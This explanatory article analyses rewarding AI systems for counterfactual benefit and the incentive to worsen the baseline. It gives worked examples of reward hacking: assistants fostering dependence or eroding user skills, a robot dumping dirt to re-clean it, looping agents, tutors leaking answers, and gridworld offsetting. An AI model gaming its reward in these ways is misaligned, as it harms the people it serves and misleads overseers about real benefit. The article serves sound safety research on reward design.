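# Incentives to worsen the comparison when an AI is rewarded for counterfactual benefit

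## Rewarding an AI for the difference it makes

Counterfactual benefit is how much better off a person is than they would have been without some act, product or adviser. Doctors and economists have long used the idea to judge treatments and public programmes. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out behaviour, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more. The reward can measure the outcome itself, such as a patient's health, a student's mark or a worker's output. It can also measure the outcome minus what would have happened without the system, so that the system gets no credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. The situation without the system is called the comparison world, or baseline.

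Because the reward subtracts the comparison, an AI can score well either by improving a person's life or by making the comparison worse. Whether the AI can affect the comparison depends on how the designer defines that comparison, and similar-sounding definitions can give opposite rankings of the same behaviour.

### Why subtract anything

The case for subtraction is clearest where a plain outcome measure has already done damage. In the 1990s New York's health department published each hospital's surgical mortality figures. Economists later found that severely ill patients fared much worse as a result, because hospitals had a reason to treat the healthiest patients. Wang, Bates and colleagues (2023) modelled this situation mathematically in *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*, with a regulator that chooses a score and a hospital that chooses whom to treat to maximise it.

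Suppose a hospital is rewarded for the average survival rate of the patients it treats. One patient has a 95% chance of surviving untreated and 96% with surgery; another has 40% untreated and 80% with surgery. The hospital does best by operating only on the healthier patient, even though surgery adds one percentage point to that patient's chance of survival and forty to the sicker patient's. In Wang and colleagues' model, the resulting loss of welfare has no upper limit, because the hospital may even treat people whom the treatment harms, provided they do well afterwards. Subtracting each patient's expected untreated outcome removes the incentive to choose patients who would do well anyway, but the hospital would still treat only the group with the largest gain, because treating anyone else would lower its average. Rewarding the total gain instead of the average aligns the hospital's best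 choice with patients' welfare, provided that the regulator has an unbiased estimate of how patients fare untreated and the hospital knows nothing relevant about them that the regulator does not.

A similar problem arises when several AI agents share one reward. An agent that contributed nothing is still rewarded when its team does well, so it learns little about the effect of its own actions. "Difference rewards" address this by giving each agent the difference between the team's actual reward and the reward the team would have received if that agent had taken a default action. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) built on this idea to train teams of units in the computer game StarCraft, but noted that the default action is hard to choose in many applications. Their method instead compares each action with an average over the actions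 the agent might have taken.

Researchers have since used difference-based rewards to train language models. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) describes training a model to write plans that a second, frozen model carries out. Part of the planner's reward is "uplift", the improvement in the frozen model's work when it has the plan. Half of the uplift always counts, and the other half is scaled by a separate model's rating of the reasoning. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) uses "uplift" for a stricter standard, which requires every type of person to do better with the algorithm than by solving the problem alone. A standard based on the average gain would allow an algorithm to help some users at the expense of others.

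### When the difference and the outcome agree

Let W(a) stand for a person's actual welfare when the AI takes action a, and B(a) for their welfare in the comparison world. The reward is

R(a) = W(a) − B(a).

Suppose first that B is the same whatever the AI does. For any two actions a and a′, the constant cancels:

R(a′) − R(a) = W(a′) − W(a).

The action with the largest difference is then also the action with the best outcome. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) note in *Counterfactual harm* that picking the treatment with the best expected result is equivalent to picking the one with the largest expected improvement over no treatment. For one person whose whole welfare enters the score, subtracting the baseline therefore changes no choice. It does change choices when the agent decides whom to serve, as the hospitals did, because each person has a different baseline. In a team, subtraction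 also removes the effect of what the other agents did, which makes learning easier.

Now let B depend on the action. The change in reward from switching from a to a′ becomes

R(a′) − R(a) = [W(a′) − W(a)] − [B(a′) − B(a)],

and this is positive exactly when

B(a) − B(a′) > W(a) − W(a′).

An act raises the AI's reward whenever it lowers the comparison by more than it lowers the real outcome. If the act worsens the comparison and leaves the person's actual life unchanged, the reward rises by the full amount of the worsening. The formula also gives no reward for an act that makes someone better off if it improves the comparison by just as much.

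The subtracted term in a difference reward must be independent of all the agent's actions, including earlier ones. Foerster and colleagues argue that any action which raises a difference reward also raises the team's true reward, because the subtracted term does not depend on the agent's action. This holds for a single step, but the subtracted term does depend on the current state of the world, which the agent's earlier actions helped to produce. An agent that maximises reward over many steps could therefore act now to lower the comparison used later. Rewards that sum improvements over time also allow this.

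### A worked example

A person working alone produces 10 units a day. With an ordinary assistant they produce 15, and if the assistant disappeared they would go back to 10. A second way of assisting yields only 14 and lets the person's skills slip, so they would produce 6 without the assistant. An assistant that spends some of its time teaching also yields 14, but the person could then produce 13 alone.

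There are two natural comparison worlds. A fixed comparison is set by the designer before the AI acts, and the AI's actions cannot change it. Here it is the 10 units the person would have produced if they had never had an assistant. A withdrawal comparison is how the person would fare if the AI vanished now, after its past influence on them.

| Way of assisting | Output with the assistant | Output after withdrawal | Score, fixed comparison | Score, withdrawal comparison |
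|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help | 15 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Help that erodes skill | 14 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Help that teaches | 14 | 13 | 4 | 1 |

Ordinary help scores higher than help that erodes skill under the fixed comparison, 5 to 4, but lower under the withdrawal comparison, 5 to 8. Help that erodes skill produces one unit less of real output but lowers the withdrawal comparison by four units. Much less damage would have been enough, because with an output of 14 it scores higher whenever unaided production falls below 9. Teaching ranks last under this rule because every skill the person acquires counts against the assistant.

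Even careful designers can end up using a withdrawal comparison, because it is easy to test by switching the assistant off for a day and counting the units produced. The fixed comparison describes a world that no one can observe once the assistant is in use. The 8 units are real in the sense that they would be lost if the assistant were switched off tomorrow. But only half of them are a true gain over working alone, and the other half make up for ability that the assistant took away.

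Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give a recent formal version of a fixed comparison. Their "baseline value" is the expected value of what would happen if no agent were deployed, starting from the state of the world when the agent becomes available. Performance below this value is detrimental. A separate set of transition probabilities governs the world without the agent, so the agent's actions cannot enter the calculation. A fixed comparison can still change over time. If the worker would have improved from 10 units to 12 through practice, the comparison rises to 12. Research on penalties for side effects uses a similar comparison, the inaction baseline, which *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines as the state of the environment had the agent done nothing throughout.

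In practice, a designer can approximate such a comparison with a control group that never receives the assistant, or with a measurement taken before the assistant starts work. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) used a prior measurement in *The Assistance Dilemma*, where they trained AI tutors for mathematics. The student was a frozen language model. Before any tutoring, they estimated how often it solved a test problem unaided, and they then rewarded the tutor for improvement over that rate. Because the estimate was made before the dialogue began, the tutor, in their words, "cannot lower its own baseline".

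A fixed comparison protects only what the designer keeps measuring. Suppose the worker has the assistant for 100 days and then works without it for another 100, with unaided output staying at the level in the table. Help that erodes skill yields 1,400 units and then 600, a total of 2,000, which is the same as working alone. Ordinary help yields 2,500 and teaching 2,700. A score that stopped at day 100 would give the eroding assistant credit for 400 extra units, the same gain as the teaching assistant, even though the eroding assistant's gain later disappears. Something similar happened with the tutors of Macina and colleagues. Training reduced one teaching technique, asking the student to work independently, to 0% of the tutor's moves. The benefit of that technique comes over a series of problems, but each training episode contained only one.

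### Three ways to lower the comparison

An agent can directly worsen the comparison by damaging the alternative a person would use without it. For example, a scheduling assistant could move all of a user's contacts into a store that only it can search. The user would be as capable as before, but arranging a meeting by hand would take an hour instead of ten minutes. If the designer scores the assistant on the time it saves compared with arranging meetings by hand today, its score would rise even though it arranges meetings no faster than before.

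Fostering dependence worsens the comparison by leaving the person less able to manage without the AI. A driver who follows spoken directions for a year may find that they can no longer cross their own town without them. A navigation app that sometimes showed the map and let the driver choose the road would leave them more able, and would score lower under a withdrawal comparison as a result. Dependence here means that the person does worse without the AI than if they had never used it. Someone who drops from 15 units back to 10 is not dependent in this sense, because they have lost only the tool's help.

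The remaining route is to cause a problem, or let one arise, and then take credit for solving it. Suppose an office's computer technician knows that a security certificate will expire on Sunday, says nothing, and restores the website on Monday morning. The repair is a large benefit if measured from the start of the outage, but compared with renewing the certificate on time, the technician has lost the office a night's trade. Unlike the other routes, this one temporarily lowers the person's actual welfare along with the comparison, so a score that starts at the low point counts only the recovery. The choice of starting moment creates this incentive, and can do so even if the designer never mentions withdrawal.

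The routes can overlap. A program that hides a user's files damages the fallback, and if it later retrieves them for a reward, it has also manufactured a problem. Distinguishing the routes is still useful because different evidence would reveal each one: the state of the alternatives, the person's unaided ability, or the history of the problem.

### An incentive is not yet behaviour

An AI may never perform an act, even if the act would increase the reward it is trained on. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and experience, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance. The learner *pursues* the incentive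 if it behaves that way. "Revealed" is the nearest equivalent of an agent noticing the opportunity, but it requires only a training process through which the gain in performance can shape the learner, not awareness.

In their simplest experiment, whether a learner manipulated what it had to predict depended on the training process. The learner predicted two numbers that were each zero on average, so the intended answer was zero for both. But a prediction above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable afterwards, and so easier to predict. Learners did not exploit this under ordinary training, which adjusts them to reduce their present error. They often did when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The measure of error was the same, but the added layer compared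 learners after an interval long enough for the manipulation to reduce their error.

These were toy problems, so applying the results to assistants is an inference, but the parallel is fairly direct. A model trained on single short conversations is unlikely to discover that dependence increases its reward, because the increase comes weeks later. A company that keeps the same reward but also uses monthly figures to choose among versions of the model may unintentionally reveal the incentive.

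Causal diagrams make incentives easier to check for. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), an agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if it could earn more reward by using its decision to control that variable. A content recommender rewarded for clicks can have such an incentive over its users' opinions. An assistant under a withdrawal comparison has one over its user's unaided ability, because its conduct affects that ability, which in turn affects its score. With a fixed comparison, its conduct cannot affect its score in this way. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes control incentives, which concern what the best possible policies would gain, from intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. It also proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility.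 Such a path does not by itself show that the agent intended the outcome.

Researchers disagree over how broadly to define an incentive. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) favours a broad definition, based on how the environment actually responds. It contrasts this with earlier work that counted only what the agent could detect in training and would call the rest an accidental side effect. The worker who can now produce only 6 units alone is equally worse off under either definition. The distinction matters for the remedy, because hiding the payoff from the training process stops an agent from learning to exploit it but does not prevent accidental harm.

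Bad behaviour also does not prove that a reward favoured it. An earlier AI tutor, described in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025), could easily have raised its student's accuracy by leaking the solution, and its designers had to balance accuracy against teaching quality. Macina and colleagues later redesigned the test so that giving away answers brought no extra reward. They trained a small tutor with and without a separate rule against giving away the solution. It did so in 31% of dialogues with the rule and 61% without it, for nearly the same measured gain. They explain that training does not remove a habit that does not reduce the reward. They ran each version only once, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

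The first cases are a textbook cleaning robot and simulated agents on small grids, where every quantity can be inspected. The next cover the philosophical account of benefit and the difference between threats and offers, where the choice of comparison world is disputed. Carbon and electricity markets provide a record of how firms behaved when their earnings depended on their own baselines. Studies of people who use AI and of trained language models provide the most direct evidence on whether anything similar happens with AI systems.

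## A cleaning robot that makes the mess it cleans

The standard example of a manufactured problem in artificial intelligence is a vacuum cleaner from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) first suggested scoring a vacuuming agent by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warned in a footnote that a clever agent would then bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In a later edition of the chapter, the agent can clean up the dirt on the floor, dump the same dirt back and clean it up again.

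Suppose the floor holds 10 units of dirt. A robot that cleans it once scores 10. If the robot then dumps the dirt back out and cleans it up three more times, it scores 40, but the floor is no cleaner than it was after the first cleaning. Each cleaning leaves the floor cleaner than it was just before, so the score includes all four cleanings, but it subtracts nothing for the three times the robot dumped the dirt.

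The textbook's remedy is to score the state of the floor instead of the robot's activity, for example by awarding one point for each clean square at each time step. To compare the measures, suppose each cleaning takes an hour of the eight-hour shift and dumping takes no time.

| Behaviour | Dirt collected | Dirt collected minus dirt dumped | Hours with a clean floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean once | 10 | 10 | 7 |
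| Clean, then dump and clean three more times | 40 | 10 | 4 |

Subtracting the dumped dirt removes the reward for dumping dirt and cleaning it up again, but the robot still scores no worse than if it had cleaned once. That can matter in training, because a learner may keep a habit that never lowers its score, as Macina and colleagues' tutors did. If the robot is scored on the hours the floor is clean, it loses a point each time it dumps dirt.

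The University of Washington course slides *Agents and environments* raise another option, a large penalty for dumping dirt. Any penalty above one point per unit would make the loop lose points overall. But the penalty covers only the act the designer thought of. A robot that left the door open on a windy day would let in dirt without dumping any. If the score instead depends on how clean the floor is, dirt lowers it regardless of how it got there. This is one reason for the textbook's general rule that designers should measure what they want in the environment, not how they think the agent should behave.

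Scoring the state of the floor has its own problems. Russell and Norvig conceded that judging how clean a floor is takes more effort than weighing the dirt. The score also includes floors that were already clean, so a robot that could choose its rooms would do best in rooms that nobody uses, much as hospitals scored on survival did best with healthy patients. The designer must also decide how to add up cleanliness over time, since a robot that does a mediocre job all day can reach the same average as one that cleans energetically between long breaks.

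The vacuum cleaner is a thought experiment about an ideally rational agent, but trained systems have also exploited rewards for activity. Some developers train language models by having a second model score each step of their reasoning. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that fairly small models trained this way produced unnecessary steps, and proposes a correction that keeps the total reward bounded. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites other studies in which models added many correct but unnecessary steps without getting more answers right. These models padded their work but did not undo it, so they illustrate the weakness of scoring activity more than they illustrate the dumping.

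### Paying for progress

Reinforcement learning is slow when the only reward comes at the end of a long task, because an agent that starts by acting at random may never get there. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Each of these rewards depends on how the agent's current state compares with its previous one.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward when it approached the goal and losing none when it moved away.

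*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture, quotes this result and illustrates it with a small numerical example. A bicycle moves along a short row of positions leading to a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 100, and every step earns −1. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1. Without discounting, a hundred of these round trips earn as much as reaching the goal, and the agent can keep making them indefinitely.

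In both the bicycle and vacuum cleaner examples, the designer counts gains but ignores losses, so the agent can create a loss without penalty and earn reward by reversing it. The distinction between gross and net benefit also matters within a single decision, but over time a gross measure lets the agent earn reward for the same gain repeatedly.

### Why a cycle earns nothing under potential-based shaping

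Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of progress reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher for states nearer the goal. For a move from state s to the next state s′, the added reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes rewards count for less the later they arrive. After one move a reward has weight γ, after two moves γ², and so on. Over three moves, from s₀ to s₃, the shaping rewards therefore contribute:

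- First move: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Second move: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Third move: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first move adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. What remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), and for n moves it is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

This is a telescoping sum, because the middle terms cancel. If there is no discounting (γ = 1) and the path ends where it began, the two remaining terms also cancel, so the cycle earns no net bonus. In Klassen's example, if the positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step back loses the bonus of 3 as well as the usual 1. The round trip therefore still loses 2, as it did without the bonus. For the cleaning robot, if the potential is minus the amount of dirt on the floor, it starts at −10 and ends at 0, so the robot earns 10 whether it cleans once or four times.

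With discounting, a loop can earn a small net shaping reward. Suppose the potential is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal, and γ is 0.99. A loop of six moves earns 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 0.06. But the loop also delays the trip to the goal by six moves, which reduces the discounted shaping reward for that trip from 1 to about 0.94, so the total is 1 either way. This result depends on how the task ends. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that the last term must not depend on what the agent does, and that designers usually ensure this by setting the potential of every final state to zero.

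Every complete path from s₀ then earns the same shaping total, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy doesn't change, just as it doesn't under a fixed comparison. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other change to the original reward, except rescaling it, may alter the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) compared the two kinds of bonus in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. Their agents had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through a single opening in either a wall or a strip of lava. Both bonuses were based on straight-line distance to the goal, but one used the potential formula, while the other rewarded moves toward the goal without penalizing moves away from it. None of the 20 agents trained with this gains-only bonus learned its task, and nearly all their test episodes contained loops. Agents trained with the potential formula averaged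 a 97% success rate on the wall task and 61% on the lava task by the end of training.

In an episode that ran out of time, the agent collected a gains-only bonus of about 11, while reaching the goal earned a task reward of less than 1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar proved that such a bonus is positive over every cycle in which the potential changes. An agent that moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever would earn a discounted bonus of about 2. Their experiments used small grids and a single learning algorithm, but the failure of all 20 runs is consistent with the proof.

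Removing the reward for loops does not guarantee that a learner will avoid them. Khabibullaev and Dandekar narrowed the agents' field of view and based the potential on the shortest path around obstacles. On the wall task, 3 of 10 agents then got stuck in loops and never learned, while every agent without shaping did. They suspected that the cause was the small remainder that discounting leaves at each step, which can add up when a learner does not weigh rewards exactly as the theorem assumes. But after they changed the potential to penalize standing still, 2 of 10 agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

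In the lava task, too, the shaping reward for a single step could differ from the total over an episode. Falling into lava ended the episode and reset the potential to zero, as if no distance to the goal remained. Halfway across, a step into the lava therefore earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, dying earned no more shaping reward than succeeding, and the agent missed out on the task reward. Yet early in training, agents with the straight-line potential died in 53% of episodes, compared with 23% for agents without shaping.

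### When the same gap earns credit every day

Telescoping prevents this exploit when the agent is compared with its own past state, as long as the record has no breaks. Suppose the cleaning robot's daily score is the dirt on the floor at opening time minus the dirt at closing time. The robot gains nothing by repeatedly dumping dirt and cleaning it up during the day. But if it dumps its 10 units after closing time and cleans them up in the morning, after four days it has scored 40 again. If the record also covered the night, the dumping and cleaning would cancel out.

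An unbroken record does not repair a withdrawal comparison. The worker in the earlier example produced 15 units a day with ordinary help and would have produced 10 without it, against 14 and 6 with help that eroded skill. For simplicity, let the skill disappear at once. Two days of the eroding help then score

(14 − 6) + (14 − 6) = 16.

The second day subtracts 6 again rather than the 14 that the first day added, so the sum doesn't telescope, and the same gap earns the same credit every day it lasts. The table compares this with a score that counts only each day's change in output from the day before, starting from the 10 units the worker produced before the assistant arrived.

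| Way of assisting, over 100 days | Total output | Sum of daily changes in output | Sum of daily gaps, withdrawal comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help | 1,500 | 5 | 500 |
| Help that erodes skill | 1,400 | 4 | 800 |

The daily changes add up to the final output minus the original 10, which ranks ordinary help first. The daily gaps put the eroding help ahead by 300 points, although it has produced 100 fewer units.

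A score that counts losses as well as gains falls when the robot dumps dirt, because the floor gets worse. Counting losses would not fix the withdrawal score, which subtracts unaided output and so rises when the worker loses skill. Ending the repeated reward would not be enough either. If the designer rewarded only changes in the gap, the rewards would add up to the final gap, and the eroding help would still score higher, by 8 to 5. Rewarding the gap every day increases that lead from 3 points to 300.

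The theorem of Ng and colleagues does not cover this case, because it concerns rewards added to a task's original reward. Here the daily gap is the whole reward, so there is no original ranking to preserve. Bahrpeyma distinguishes such additions from rewards that replace the original, which have no comparable guarantee without a separate argument linking the two. Suppose the designer kept the worker's output as the main reward and added only the changes in the withdrawal gap, starting from zero. Over 100 days, ordinary help would earn 1,500 + 5 and the eroding help 1,400 + 8, so ordinary help would still rank higher. Setting the final potential to zero would cancel the 5 and the 8 too.

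## A vase on a conveyor belt: baselines in impact penalties

A robot told to carry a box across a room may walk straight through a vase, because its reward depends only on the box. Researchers call such unneeded damage a side effect. No designer can list every object that a robot should leave alone, so several groups have proposed an impact penalty, which penalizes changes to the world in general. To apply one, the designer has to specify what the world would have looked like otherwise. Work on these penalties has therefore run into many of the problems that a reward for counterfactual benefit raises, even though the penalties discourage departures from that alternative world instead of rewarding improvements on it.

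In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, researchers at the AI company DeepMind give the agent this reward at every step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world and s′ is the baseline state. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets how heavily the deviation counts. The agent can still cause a deviation when the reward for doing so exceeds the penalty. If asked for an omelette, it breaks the eggs, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty for breaking them. It walks around a vase if the small delay reduces its reward by less than the penalty for breaking the vase. The designer chooses the baseline and the measure of deviation separately, and may choose either one badly.

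### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This works well as long as only the agent changes anything. To show what happens when other things change too, the researchers built a small simulated sushi restaurant, a gridworld in which an agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it arrives. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, and can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent receives a penalty. It can avoid the penalty by knocking the dish off the belt before the customer gets it, which the researchers call interference.

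The inaction baseline removes the problem by comparing the current state with the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal and has no reason to prevent it.

The inaction baseline fails in a second gridworld. This time the belt carries a vase, which breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the impact measure penalizes the agent for it at every step after the rescue. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step and 17 steps remain. The agent loses 17 if it leaves the vase in safety. If it puts the vase back on the belt, the vase breaks and the penalty ends within a few steps, and the agent keeps the 50 it has already earned. Undoing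 the effects of its own earlier actions to return to the baseline is called offsetting.

The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped just its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, skipping an action leaves it off the belt, so the vase is intact in the comparison too. The agent is therefore penalized for the rescue only once, when it collects the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue afterward.

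The inaction baseline is a fixed comparison, while the stepwise baseline is closer to a withdrawal comparison. The stepwise baseline keeps the agent's earlier actions in the comparison and removes only the latest one. This prevents offsetting but also causes most of the baseline's faults.

### What the agents learned to do

The researchers combined each baseline with three measures of deviation. Unreachability measures how hard it would be to get from the current state to the baseline state. Relative reachability considers every possible state x, and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

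d = (1/N) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where N is the number of states and R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already at x, less if x is some steps away, and 0 if it is out of reach. Attainable utility replaces the list of states with a list of possible goals, and measures how much the agent's ability to achieve each of them has changed.

The agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the future reward for every action in every state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, starting with random actions, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 episodes, and not exploring in the last 1,000. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds. They scored behaviour on a scale the agents never saw, from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best possible. For each penalty they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with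 the highest score, so a penalty that failed did so even at the best of these settings. The successes are less impressive, because a designer outside a simulation has no hidden score to use when choosing β.

A third gridworld tested the measures of deviation. A box blocks the agent's way, and the agent can push it into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere it can be moved back from.

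| Measure of deviation | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Passed with every baseline | Failed with the inaction baseline if discounted | Failed with every baseline |
| Relative reachability | Failed with the starting state | Failed with the inaction baseline in three of four versions | Passed with every baseline |
| Attainable utility | Failed with the starting state | Failed or gave mixed results with the inaction baseline | Passed with every baseline |

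Only the stepwise baseline passed all three tests with every version of relative reachability and attainable utility. One version of relative reachability also passed with the inaction baseline. That version ignored how long a state takes to reach and penalized only losses of reachability. Taking the vase off the belt therefore brought no penalty for the agent to offset, because it could always put the vase back.

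Unreachability passed the sushi test only because the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and could not influence any choice. This insensitivity also made it fail the box test. Both ways of pushing the box were irreversible, so both incurred the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter route.

Agents with no penalty scored 0.98 on the vase task and 0.8 on the sushi task. They had no reason to put the vase back or take the customer's dinner. Agents penalised against the wrong baseline scored 0 on the same tasks, so the penalty itself caused those actions.

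### Harm that arrives late

In its plain form, the stepwise baseline does not penalize delayed harm. Suppose the agent puts an intact vase on the belt. At the next step the vase is still intact, as it would have been if the agent had not acted, so the agent receives no penalty. A few steps later the vase falls and breaks. By then, skipping the latest action would not have saved it, so the vase is also broken in the comparison world, and the agent again receives no penalty.

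The repair is an inaction rollout, a projection of what follows from a state if the agent does nothing from then on. The researchers run one projection from the actual state and another from the baseline state, and compare the two. After the agent has put the vase on the belt, the first projection ends with a broken vase and the second with an intact one, so the agent pays at the moment it creates the danger. An earlier method compared the projections at a single future step, which misses any harm that comes later. The researchers instead used a weighted average over the whole projected future:

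RV(s) = (1 − γ)(V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …),

where s₀ is the state itself, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow if the agent does nothing, and V is the value of each according to the chosen measure. They took these projections from a perfect model of the gridworld. No such model exists for a person who uses an AI assistant.

### When the gap earns a reward

An impact penalty gives the agent a reason to shrink the gap between the actual world and a baseline, while a benefit reward gives it a reason to widen that gap. This reverses some of the results. Under a benefit reward with an inaction baseline, the agent that rescued the vase would lose its credit by putting it back, so it has no reason to offset, but it may have a reason to stage the rescue.

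The difference also shows in how researchers define interference. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes a formal test. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, when the task reward is set to zero and only the extra reward or penalty for side effects remains, some policy earns more than the default policy, such as doing nothing. A simple reward for preserving the agent's ability to carry out later tasks failed this test, because the agent could earn more by saving the sushi for later use. The paper therefore adds an imaginary reference agent that starts each later task from the baseline state. If the real agent needs n steps to complete the later task and the reference agent needs n′, the reward is γ raised to the larger of n and n′. The real agent loses reward if it is slower than the reference agent but gains nothing by being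 faster.

This worked on the sushi task. Adding the reference agent reduced interference from an average of 0.64 times per episode to 0.05 for agents that estimated their later prospects with a small neural network. Agents that calculated their prospects exactly went from interfering every time to never interfering.

A benefit reward fails the same test by design, because doing nothing earns zero and the designer wants the AI to earn more by helping. The cap that Krakovna and colleagues used would remove the incentive, but it would also remove any reward for leaving people better off than the baseline. A benefit reward therefore fails this test whether the rescue is genuine or staged.

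The vase task can illustrate the problem if the agent is rewarded for benefit instead of penalized for impact. This version is not one of the published experiments. An intact vase is worth 10 and a broken one 0. A vase on the last square of the belt breaks at the next step unless the agent lifts it off. After each step, the agent earns the vase's current value minus the value it would have had if the agent had done nothing during that step.

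The vase starts on the floor, out of danger. The agent puts it on the last square of the belt. The vase is intact, and would have been intact on the floor, so the agent earns 10 − 10 = 0. Then the agent moves it back to the floor. The vase is intact, but would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent earns 10 − 0 = 10. The agent can repeat these two steps, earning another 10 each time without making anyone better off.

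Inaction rollouts add a penalty for the first move, putting the vase on the belt. If the agent did nothing after that move, the vase would break, whereas on the floor it would have lasted. The agent therefore earns 0 − 10 = −10 for the first move and +10 for the rescue. The third option fixes the baseline at the start and scores the agent at the end on the value of the vase minus the value it would have had if the agent had never acted.

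| Behaviour | One-step comparison | One-step comparison with rollouts | Baseline fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase starts on the belt, agent rescues it once | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Vase starts on the belt, agent rescues it, then puts it back and rescues it four more times | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Vase starts on the floor, agent puts it on the belt and rescues it, five times | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns agree for a general reason. Let P(s) be the eventual value of the vase if the agent does nothing from state s onwards. Skipping one step and then doing nothing forever is the same as doing nothing forever, so the projection from the comparison state is simply P(sₜ). The reward for each step is then

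P(sₜ₊₁) − P(sₜ),

and over an episode these differences telescope, as potential-based shaping rewards do, to P at the end minus P at the start. Discounting doesn't reopen the loophole if the projection and the agent use the same rate. With γ = 0.99 and the weighted average above, a vase that is about to fall has a projected value of 0.1, because it is still intact for one step. Putting it on the belt therefore costs 9.9. The rescue earns 10 one step later, which discounting reduces to 9.9.

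As with the cleaning robot, the cancellation fails if the designer counts gains but not losses, because putting the vase on the belt no longer carries a penalty.

The cancellation also depends on the projection covering enough steps. Suppose the belt is 30 squares long and the projection covers 10 steps. The agent puts the vase on at the far end and gets no penalty, because the projection stops before the vase would fall. It waits until the vase is 5 squares from the edge, lifts it off and earns 10. Similarly, if an assistant erodes a person's skills over months, a projection that covered only the next few conversations would miss most of the loss.

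### The driver who cannot stop

Doing nothing is a reasonable default for a robot in a quiet room but a poor one for a driver. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* raises this objection to its own method, using the example of a car on a winding road that will crash if its driver does nothing. If the agent's actions are always compared with that crash, it receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Continuing to follow the road would be a better default, but the researchers concede that such a default is hard to define without knowing the task.

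In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) extend the objection to the inaction baseline. If an AI takes over from a human driver at speed, doing nothing from the start also ends in a crash. They note that an expert could write a safe default policy for each job, but that this takes time and isn't always possible. They regard safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an unsolved problem.

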